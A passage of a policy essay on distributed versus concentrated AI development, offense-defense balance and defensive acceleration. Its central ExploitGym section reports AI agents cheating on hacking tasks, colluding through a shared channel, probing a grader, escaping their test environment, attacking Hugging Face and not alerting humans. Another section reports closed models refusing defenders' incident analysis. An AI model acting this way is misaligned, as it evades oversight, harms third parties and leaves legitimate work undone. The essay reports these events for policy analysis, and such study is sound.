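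AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. We can't work out the value of c for dangerous acts from ordinary test questions, but these results are a reason to doubt that c is close to zero.

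More checkers also raise more false alarms. If each of five checkers independently objects to 1 per cent of harmless acts, 4.9 per cent of those acts will draw at least one objection. With a million harmless acts a day, somebody would have to investigate about 49,000 mistaken reports. Brin's rewards for denouncing rivals could raise that number unless false accusations carried a penalty.

### One Western project or several

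Outside checks may not require thousands of powerful AI systems. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Merging would end the race between Western developers, but it is less clear whether it would ease or intensify the race with China, or make the technology easier to protect from theft.

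Forethought finds it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guesses it would be bad because it would concentrate power. With several projects, staff at one could use their own advanced AI to examine another's models, perhaps even for hidden loyalties that could help someone stage a coup. Forethought calls its analysis rough and recommends working to improve whichever arrangement emerges rather than pushing for a merger.

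### The racing model

Several AI projects may compete by neglecting safety. Bostrom raised this objection to openness in 2017. He, Armstrong and Shulman had already modelled the problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

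The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, every team chooses:

s = μ / (n × e), or 1 if that is smaller

If every team knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the top two, Δ, matters. When the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. This is worthwhile if s − Δ exceeds (1 − e)s, the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ / e, with a maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to challenge it.

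The table applies these formulas to teams with full enmity (e = 1). A higher μ means skill matters more than risk-taking in deciding the winner.

| Teams | Role of skill | Chance of disaster, capabilities unknown | Average chance of disaster, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low (μ = 1) | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | Low (μ = 1) | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | High (μ = 4) | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | High (μ = 4) | 20% | 45% |

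More teams make a disaster more likely in every column. More information about the teams' capabilities does too, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that learns it has a close rival becomes less cautious, and one that learns it is well ahead becomes more cautious, but the first effect is larger. This is a problem for supporters of distributed checks, because outsiders need information about a developer's models to check that developer.

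The percentages depend on the harsh assumptions that there is one race with one winner, each team chooses its safety level only once, and no government intervenes. In 2026, by contrast, developers release a new model every few months and rivals soon catch up, so losing one round hurts them much less.

The model also counts only teams trying to build the most advanced AI, so a thousand hospitals running open-weight AI add nothing to n. Open weights do reduce safety in the model, though, if they help a weaker developer close in on the leader.

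### Failures that no single system causes

Some dangers would remain even if developers were careful. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or AI system is the cause. In one of them, companies automate their management, then their other jobs, because companies that don't automate lose business. The automated companies trade mostly with each other and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies run by people. It keeps growing and uses up resources that people need to survive. Critch attributes the outcome to competitive pressure, which replacing any one of the companies would not remove.

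An AI system could serve a company's owners faithfully and still help destroy things those owners need. Suppose 1,000 companies have one owner each, and each company can earn an extra $1 million from a process that does $10 million of harm, spread evenly over all the owners. Each owner suffers only $10,000 of harm from their own company's process, so a faithful AI would recommend it. If all the companies follow that advice, every owner gains $1 million and loses $10 million. Governments deal with such problems through taxes and pollution laws, so this outcome also requires governments to fail.

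*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how that could happen. Like Drago and Laine, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose influence once AI does their work. They apply this to culture and government as well as the economy, and add that losses in one area weaken defences in another. For example, AI companies with most of the economy's money can lobby for favourable laws, while AI-made news and entertainment can make those laws popular. Having many competing AI systems would not prevent this, and their competition could speed it up.

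Other failures come from the way AI systems deal with each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides them into three types:

- *Miscoordination*: systems with the same goal get in each other's way, like two people who keep stepping to the same side in a corridor.
- *Conflict*: systems with different goals fail to reach an agreement that would be better for all of them.
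- *Collusion*: systems cooperate when people need them to compete or check one another.

Separate communication channels and different training make it harder for AI systems to collude, but may also make it harder for them to coordinate in an emergency. *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, treats failures in the interaction between AI agents separately from failures in the practices used to govern them.

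### Experiments on collusion and cooperation

Some pricing programs have colluded without anyone telling them to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating, and responded to a price cut with a temporary price war. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that GPT-4 also arrived at high prices, and that small changes to the wording of its instructions changed those prices substantially.

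Language models did worse in a test where people would have wanted them to cooperate. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues gave groups of models a shared resource, such as fish in a lake, that would run out if they took too much. Most models exhausted it, and even the best model preserved it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs.

These experiments used artificial settings and models that are now old, but they show that AI systems can collude without a secret plan or a hostile motive, as the pricing programs did when their only goal was to make money.

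### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI inadvertently created a much larger test while running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later examined about 1,300 of the agents' records and described the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

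OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. According to ExploitGym's designers, this was impossible for about 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within about a day some had found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board.

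The agents soon worked out how to generate the proof without breaking in. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had cheated, so they tried to find out how the scorer worked. Some looked for clues on Hugging Face and broke into its servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, including over 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began.

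Many of them noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One continued, reasoning that its task was impossible and "peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account. They found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some agents instead posted their concerns on the message board, where most of the readers were taking part in the attack.

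If each of the 700 agents had had an independent 1 per cent chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so would have been only about 0.09 per cent. Either each agent's chance was far below 1 per cent or the agents did not behave independently.

The agents also kept cooperating when it went against their self-interest. Some ran risky experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Agents with longer left to run recruited volunteers from those that were nearly finished.

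They also invented something like Brin's registered identities. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could verify their messages. Brin wanted identities so that AI systems could hold each other to account, but these agents used them to coordinate better.

The records were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first AI analyst's report did not make clear that this was malicious, and a second analyst's review suggested that the report might have overstated the concern. The investigators caught that mistake, but they could not rule out that the model had missed others or deliberately misled them.

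### Why related models are only a partial test

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran the same internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar training and similar tasks, and an OpenAI researcher noted that they had learned to collaborate in some situations. In the checking formula, c was probably very high. Nothing rewarded an agent for reporting the others, and the agents had no obvious way to reach a person. Brin and Drexler both propose almost the opposite conditions.

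The group was also unusual, so we can't conclude that 90 per cent of all the agents would have attacked Hugging Face. Its members had found the message board, often because they were already trying to cheat, and most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the group.

The incident still weakens the case for one of Drexler's safeguards, because OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and they communicated anyway, through software they needed for their work. The incident also resembles how companies use AI, since a company that wants 1,000 agents will usually run 1,000 copies of one model. A fairer test would mix models from several developers, give each agent a simple way to contact a person and reward accurate reports.

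### A single system without a rival

Concentrating AI in one project would end the race, but it would also remove the rivals that could expose the project's faults. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that, if AI progress sped up enough, the first project to build AGI would become a world government in practice. In the checking formula, a project without rivals is close to k = 0, where every dangerous act gets through. The project could build internal checks, but whoever controlled it could weaken them or switch them off.

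A dominant AI might still show some restraint. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies economic theories about rulers to a superintelligent AI that wants to acquire resources. Rulers have a reason not to take too much from subjects who can move to another country, but even a ruler without competitors may hold back, because taking everything would leave people nothing to produce with next year. In Thompson's model, the AI stops short of taking everything under "surprisingly weak conditions".

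That is limited comfort, because people could keep some of their property and still have no say in how the AI ruled them. The second reason for restraint also depends on people producing something the AI wants, and Drago and Laine expect automation to end that.

In the racing model, several developers could compete without cutting safety if every team had to meet the same high safety standard. No team could gain an advantage by going below it, and the most capable team would win. But the standard would have to be global, like Amodei's proposed testing, and someone would need enough access to each developer's models to enforce it.

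## Whether equal access helps defenders or attackers more

If attackers and defenders have the same AI model, which side gains more depends on what each was missing. A software company that learns of a flaw can often fix it within weeks, but a health ministry that knows exactly what a new virus looks like still has to test and manufacture a vaccine.

### What decides who gains

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing research prevents more misuse than it assists. Attackers benefit only from knowledge they can use and would not have obtained anyway. The attackers who benefit most are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. Publishing a model's weights helps people who could run the model but could not afford to train it.

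Defenders also need a remedy that works and a way to get it to everyone at risk. The fields that Shevlane and Dafoe compare differ greatly in both:

| Published knowledge | Remedy | Getting it to people |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software | Usually a repair within weeks | Often an automatic update |
| How to make a new virus | Sometimes a vaccine, though none exists for HIV | Vaccinating the population |
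| How to copy a building's master key | Giving up master keys | Changing locks by hand |
| How to enrich uranium for a bomb | No adequate defence | Nothing to distribute |

The third row comes from the cryptographer Matt Blaze, who in 2003 published a way to make a master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The last row covers the design of a uranium centrifuge, which helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour defend against one.

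Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides of the GPT-2 dispute had borrowed ideas from computer security, where publication often favours defence. They tentatively concluded that publication in AI would make people less secure in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only deliberate misuse, so their conclusion does not account for the wider benefits of openness or the danger of concentrated power.

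They would also disregard the argument that a release adds little to what others have published or soon will, and would have researchers ask what rule the whole field should follow. That departs from the marginal-risk test of Kapoor and colleagues, but it avoids the problem of many small increases in risk adding up to a large one.

### How the balance changes as both sides improve

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) finds that if attackers and defenders both become twice as capable, the changes usually don't cancel out. In its simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment on both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

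They compare this to a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall does little good because an invader can go round it, so the second half adds much more protection than the first. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through the gap in 1940.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together enough to produce this pattern:

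- A defender who fully covers a point can hold it.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- With less investment, the attacker can find at least one poorly covered point.
- Getting through at one point is enough for the attacker to achieve something.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. A ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. If both sides keep adding missiles, more and more of the attacker's will get through.

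### Ten software flaws

Software fits the conditions better, because a program has a limited number of flaws and a repaired flaw is useless to an attacker. Suppose that a program has ten flaws. The attacker and the defender each find any particular flaw with probability x, independently of each other, and the defender repairs everything it finds before the attacker can use it. An attacker can then use a flaw only by finding it, with probability x, when the defender has missed it, with probability 1 − x. The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is:

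1 − (1 − x(1 − x))^10

When x is 0.1, this comes to 61 per cent. It rises to 94 per cent when x is 0.5, then falls to 9.5 per cent when x is 0.99.

At the low end, the defender's work hardly matters because the two sides mostly find different flaws. With no defender, an attacker who found each flaw with probability 0.1 would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one, and the defender lowers the risk by only four percentage points. At the high end, the defender finds nearly every flaw and leaves the attacker little to use.

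Giving both sides a better model can therefore make software less safe for years before it makes it safer. If only the defender improved, from 0.1 to 0.9, the risk would immediately drop to about 10 per cent, which is the reason for giving defenders a head start.

Equal access may also help defenders by leading both sides to find the same flaws, which the defender can then repair. In the formula, the two sides' discoveries are independent, but Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools may find more of the same flaws than people do. If the two sides' results matched for 80 per cent of flaws and were independent for the rest, the risk at x = 0.5 would fall from 94 to 40 per cent.

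The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. In practice, programmers keep introducing flaws as they write new code, so defenders have to find flaws faster than new ones appear.

### When repairs come late

The most fragile assumption is that repairs always arrive in time. Let r be the share of discovered flaws that the defender repairs before the attacker can use them. The formula becomes:

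1 − (1 − x(1 − rx))^10

| Chance of finding each flaw (x) | All repairs in time (r = 1) | 90% in time (r = 0.9) | Half in time (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 61% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 85% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.5% | 68% | 99.9% |

If one repair in ten comes late, defenders are worse off when both sides have nearly perfect tools for finding flaws than when both have poor ones. If half or more come late, every equal improvement in those tools helps the attacker.

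A company can fix its own website immediately, but software on other people's machines stays vulnerable until they install the update. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. GLM-5.3, for example, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

Suppose customers install an update 30 days after its release. If attackers need 20 days to turn it into a working attack, customers are exposed for ten days. If AI cuts those 20 days to one, customers are exposed for 29 days, even though the software company releases updates as quickly as before.

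### What the best models do with real flaws

*OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes results from the paper that introduced ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises behind the July attack. The exercises use 898 real flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel. Each model receives a known flaw and has to build a working attack on it. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times, GPT-5.5 120 times and GPT-5.4 54 times. Every other model succeeded fewer than 15 times.

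In May 2026, only three models, all closed, were much good at this task, and even the best failed on more than four-fifths of the flaws. But a defender can usually repair a known flaw without building an attack on it, so wider access to this skill mainly helps attackers exploit flaws before people install the repairs.

Finding unknown flaws helps both attackers and defenders. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages. Willison (2026) reports that JFrog, in its release notes for a new version of Artifactory, credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws. The agents used the flaw in an attack, but its discovery also led to an update that protected every customer who installed it.

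### The defenders at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's staff had to respond to the July attack without knowing who was behind it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged a problem, and its staff then had to make sense of a log of more than 17,000 events.

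Hugging Face started with leading closed models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the developers' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

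Other defenders have had similar trouble. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused a team's security requests. In *The safety penalty*, a post for the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams during incidents.

Open models can also do some of this work well. LeMagIT's *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité* describes an analyst at the security firm Huntress who gave the same task to the open model Kimi K3 and to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude was faster, but K3 found a technical clue that Claude missed. This was a single comparison, and Sonnet 4.6 was not Anthropic's strongest model.

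Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue, quoted in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, concluded that defenders everywhere need more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones". His company is more cautious in its written account. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own computers before an incident, but adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

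The case is strong evidence that blanket refusals can hurt defenders, but weaker evidence that open release helps defenders more than attackers. GLM-5.2 helped reconstruct the attack. Hugging Face does not claim that the model stopped it, although CNA's headline implies this. The attacking agents were also running OpenAI's own models with reduced safeguards, so we can learn little from the case about what criminals do with open models.

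Better screening might have avoided the problem. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI announced that it had admitted the company to its trusted access programme, too late for the first analysis. Hugging Face had already revoked the stolen credentials by the time OpenAI contacted it about them on 20 July (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

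Refusals also don't stop every attacker. CNA reports that attackers in recent breaches got models to help by presenting the attacks as defensive work. Attackers can also use the thousands of open models that people have already modified to remove refusals. An attacker can spend weeks looking for a model that will help, while a company under attack may have only hours. Defenders therefore need to arrange access beforehand, through either an approved account or an open model.

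### Viruses and vaccines

Amodei's main counterexample to the July letter was biology. In his statement for Anthropic, he worried that capable models could help people quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take several years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines.

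*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* adds that making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines and stockpiles cost billions. More than 1,500 pathogens are known to infect humans. An attacker can choose one and fail several times before succeeding, but defenders have to prepare for all of them.

Amodei's timetable is somewhat too pessimistic about the first doses. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, though much of the world waited far longer. But those 11 months support his argument, because Moderna designed its vaccine within days, and trials and manufacturing took most of the remaining time. A better AI model could save little time on design, and it can't make volunteers' immune systems respond faster.

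An outbreak can spread widely in 11 months. If infections double every week, ten cases become about 10 million in 20 weeks. Vaccines made after an attack therefore can't provide the complete coverage that eventually favours the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models.

### Detection, clean air and the difficulty of production

Some defences don't depend on knowing the virus in advance. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons* describes two. One is to sequence the genetic material in samples routinely, without looking for a particular pathogen, so that health officials notice a new one early. The other is far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that, according to the report, can inactivate more than 95 per cent of airborne pathogens in occupied rooms without harming people. The report is a secondary source, so this figure is only a rough guide.

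Early detection helps, but not enough on its own. If infections double every week, noticing an outbreak at 100 cases instead of 10,000 gains between six and seven weeks. That might allow doctors to isolate the first patients, but it takes much longer to make a vaccine.

Clean air could do more because it slows every airborne disease at once. If each infected person would infect 2.5 others, the outbreak shrinks when defenders prevent more than 60 per cent of those infections. If far-UVC lamps prevented 95 per cent of transmission in the rooms that had them, defenders would need to install them where about 63 per cent of all transmission would otherwise occur. That would take a huge building programme, but once it was finished, an attacker could not defeat it just by choosing a different airborne virus. EA Crux Project expects that defence may eventually win, but that the danger will be greatest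 in the years before people have installed such protections.

Whether those years are dangerous depends partly on how hard it is to make a virus. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that successful biological attacks are extremely rare, and that would-be attackers seldom have the expertise and resources. Amodei accepts that this shortage has protected people so far, but fears that AI will end it. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026) quotes his concern that "a genius in everyone's pocket" could guide an ordinary person through each step. The trial of novices found no significant advantage from AI, but it tested models from mid-2025.

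If attackers still mainly lack practical skill, giving everyone the same model helps them little, and governments have time to build defences. If they mainly lack knowledge, they gain as soon as they have the model, while defenders still have to wait for trials, factories and building work. Amodei is therefore right that equal access would not help both sides equally in biology, but he has not shown that attackers could already act as quickly as he fears.

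### Fraud and persuasion

Fraud often exploits a habit that people have good reason to keep. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The trick worked because people recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that. Warning everybody to distrust what they hear may make them doubt genuine calls too.

A company can require staff to call back on a known number before they transfer money. This rule needs no AI and works however convincing impersonation becomes, but it is much harder to get every household to follow it.

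Automatically detecting AI-generated speech or text has practical problems. Monitoring phone calls would invade people's privacy and flag many innocent conversations. Attackers can also use a public detector to improve their fakes. Grover was a 2019 model that wrote fake news articles. When its developers removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the developers retrained the detector on many new examples.

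The main defenders against online deception are often large platforms such as Facebook, which have their own AI researchers. Shevlane and Dafoe think these companies are the most likely to discover useful techniques on their own, so attackers may learn more than the platforms do when those techniques are published.

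## Defensive acceleration

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is a proposal to develop protections such as air filters and well-tested software faster than the technologies they guard against. These protect people without anyone having to decide who may use AI. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, set out the proposal in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Fortune (2023) describes the essay as a response to the investor Marc Andreessen, whose manifesto had called for faster technological progress in general.

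The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and "differential", which means speeding up some technologies more than others. A technology qualifies if it helps people protect themselves more than it helps anyone attack them, and if it doesn't give a central authority more power. The second condition rules out Bostrom's wearable surveillance tags.

### Against acceleration and central control

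Buterin agrees with accelerationists that delay does harm, and thinks regulators approved COVID-19 tests and vaccines too slowly. But he wants to accelerate only some technologies. He argues in *d/acc* (2025) that where attacking is easier than defending, people face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of permanent rule by someone who offers them protection. Spreading power doesn't help if it leads to a war that the strongest side wins.

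His model is Switzerland, where mountains make invasion difficult and the regions keep much of the power. He would like technology to give other places the same advantage. He admits that strong defences don't guarantee good government, because distance from a central power can leave local strongmen free to oppress people.

Buterin distrusts central control because AI may free rulers from their dependence on officials, as Forethought also warns, and let them watch everyone. In 2023, OpenAI served over 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and he fears that similar methods would let 500 people control a country. He also ran nine social media polls asking whether people would prefer advanced AI to be monopolised by a single group or delayed by ten years for everyone. A majority chose delay in all nine, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. The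 polls were small and mostly reached people who followed him, so they are weak evidence of what the public wants.

### Four kinds of protection

Buterin divides defensive technology into four fields:

| Field | What it protects against | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War or disaster that cuts off supplies | Solar panels and batteries, satellite internet |
| Biological | Airborne disease | Air filters, far-UVC lamps, open-source vaccines, cheap tests |
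| Cyber | Hacking and theft | Security chips in phones, browsers that isolate web applications |
| Information | Scams and falsehoods | Community Notes, prediction markets, warnings in payment software |

The last two differ in how easily people agree on who the attacker is. Nearly everyone recognises a thief who empties a bank account, but people disagree about what counts as misinformation. Community Notes, on the social network X, therefore shows a correction only when users from different political camps approve of it.

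One of his cyber tools, the zero-knowledge proof, could make gated access less intrusive. It lets someone prove a fact, such as their citizenship, without revealing anything else. With such proofs, Anthropic might have been able to keep Fable 5 running for Americans in June 2026 without collecting their passports. But easier checks would also make it easier to exclude foreigners.

Some of Buterin's examples don't meet his second condition. He praises the Starlink satellite network for keeping Ukraine connected during the war, but one company, SpaceX, runs it and can cut customers off.

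### Two related proposals

Buterin calls d/acc a rebranding of differential technology development, with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing the order in which technologies arrive, by delaying those that increase a risk and advancing those that reduce it. Risk-reducing technologies can make a risky technology safer, defend against it or replace it. For example, engineers are already introducing new encryption methods before quantum computers can break the old ones.

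This approach doesn't favor any particular holder of power, so a government could follow it by banning some research and keeping other research secret. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg doubts that bans alone are enough. He finds that they work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority makes the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. By that test, limiting the training of the largest models is much more practical than banning people from running models they have already downloaded.

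It can also be hard to tell which technologies are dangerous. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military use for it. American engineers then used it to design a stealth bomber.

However, Sandberg points out that the unilateralist's curse becomes an advantage for projects that really are beneficial, since only one funder has to recognise their value. If five funders each have an independent 30 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one funds the project is 83 per cent.

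Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour defence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that cited the history of nuclear controls. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and reject nonproliferation as a general policy. They think it would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone relying on a few providers, whose failures would affect everybody. They prefer resilience, the ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong. A model often can't distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, so they would put more of the protection in email filters and other systems that a fraudster still has to get past.

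The two proposals call for many of the same defences but rest on different forecasts. Buterin takes superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) seriously and would accept emergency limits on computing power, while Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures against such speculative risks could do more harm than good. Their forecast of slow adoption is less reassuring about misuse. Budgets, training and regulation may delay a hospital's adoption of new software for years, but a criminal can start using a model the day it comes out.

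### Who pays for defence

Markets tend to undersupply defences that also protect people who don't pay for them. Suppose a far-UVC lamp costs an employer $1,000 and prevents illness that would have cost $3,000, only $500 of it to the employer. The employer would lose $500 by buying the lamp, even though society as a whole would gain $2,000.

Decentralisation makes this harder, as Buterin acknowledges. A company can charge high prices for a vaccine that only it can make, but not for one whose recipe it has published. He therefore wants public funding without central planners, and has promoted a method called quadratic funding. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, with a common fund adding whatever the donors did not give:

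(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

A project with 100 donors who give $1 each would receive $10,000, while one with a single $100 donor would receive only $100. This rewards projects that many people value, but it also rewards publicity. In one early round on Ethereum, Twitter influencers were among the highest earners. Buterin's newer method, deep funding, asks jurors simpler questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models estimate the answers to the questions no juror has seen, and the method gives the most weight to the models whose answers best match the jurors'.

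A government that buys a defence early, while it is still expensive, can also make it cheaper for everyone who buys later. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number sold, a rate Sandberg considers fairly typical of manufactured goods. If lamps followed the same pattern, ten doublings would cut their price by 89 per cent.

### What people have funded and built

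Buterin supports biological defence mainly through Balvi, a fund that grew out of a windfall of Shiba Inu cryptocurrency in 2021. It has paid for research on far-UVC light, air filters in India and Sri Lanka, vaccine projects such as RaDVaC and PopVax, and software that searches public data for outbreaks. Balvi requires the projects to be open source. *My techno-optimism* describes these grants but doesn't give their amounts or any measured effect on disease.

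The investment firm Entrepreneur First set up a programme for founders of defensive technology companies. According to 80,000 Hours, it pays their living expenses for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in each company. This arrangement could suit a business selling security software, but it does little for protections that nobody can sell.

Hundreds of people used Zupass, an application built on zero-knowledge proofs, at a gathering in Montenegro in 2023, and thousands later used it for conference tickets. In Taiwan, people can scan suspicious messages on their own phones with an app called Message Checker. These projects show that decentralised tools can work, but managing conference tickets is much easier than managing a pandemic. Buterin wrote in January 2025 that the leading projects in most of the fields he discussed, including vaccines, were still proprietary.

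### Tools that also help attackers

Many defensive tools are also useful for attack, most clearly AI that finds software flaws. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin accepts that attackers would do well for a while if they alone had such a tool. But if everyone had it, programmers could remove the flaws before releasing their software. This avoids the problem of late repairs, because attackers would never have a vulnerable version to work on.

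That works only for new software. Hospitals and power companies often run software that is many years old, and someone has to find and fix its flaws while attackers search for them too. Another promising technique is formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. It gives no protection if the specification is wrong, and Buterin expects such mistakes to persist because human intentions are complicated. His evidence that software is becoming more secure is also thin, since it is a trend line for bugs per 1,000 lines of code from a survey compiled by an AI research tool.

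### Liability and a pause

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said that society could build all these defences if very powerful AI was 50 years away. But if AGI was three years away and superintelligence three years after that, society would also have to slow down the dangerous technology. *d/acc* proposes two ways to do this.

The first is legal liability, starting with the people who use AI. If they had to pay for the harm it caused, they would want tools that reliably did what they asked. But users may be anonymous or unable to pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider extending liability to developers and to companies that offer models as a service. He also suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable, which would give every laboratory and data centre a reason to improve its security.

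Buterin describes developer liability as a tax on control, under which people may build things they don't control but must use some of any control they keep to protect the public. This avoids punishing developers of open models for failing to monitor the people who use them. Taken literally, though, it would let a developer escape responsibility by publishing a model's weights.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, to keep working. Consumer devices would be exempt. The same signatures would apply to every chip, so nobody could switch off one country or company while letting another continue. A government could use Hendrycks and colleagues' reauthorisation scheme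 against its critics, and Buterin's design would avoid much of that risk.

It is still a central switch, and any one of the three bodies could cause a shutdown by refusing to sign. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance a year of refusing for reasons unrelated to safety, the chance of an unnecessary shutdown would be about 14 per cent a year. A shutdown would also take computing power away from defenders. Buterin therefore accepts considerable central control in an emergency, though he tries to prevent anyone from applying it selectively.

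The pause would delay developers for only a limited time. If better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for a given capability threefold each year, developers would make up for a 90 per cent cut in about two years and a 99 per cent cut in about four. The pause might also slow research on algorithms, which would make the delay longer. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

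*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why such a delay can be valuable even if temporary. People learn more about the danger while they wait, and they may also find a way to remove it. In the model, their rate of success either stays constant or falls as the technology grows in scale. If the rate were constant and success took five years on average, a two-year pause would give them a 33 per cent chance of removing the danger before it ended.

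Coordination is another obstacle. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that governments probably could not easily agree to delay every risky technology, but that an extra year before superintelligent AI might still reduce the total risk.

### Could local defences stop a superintelligence?

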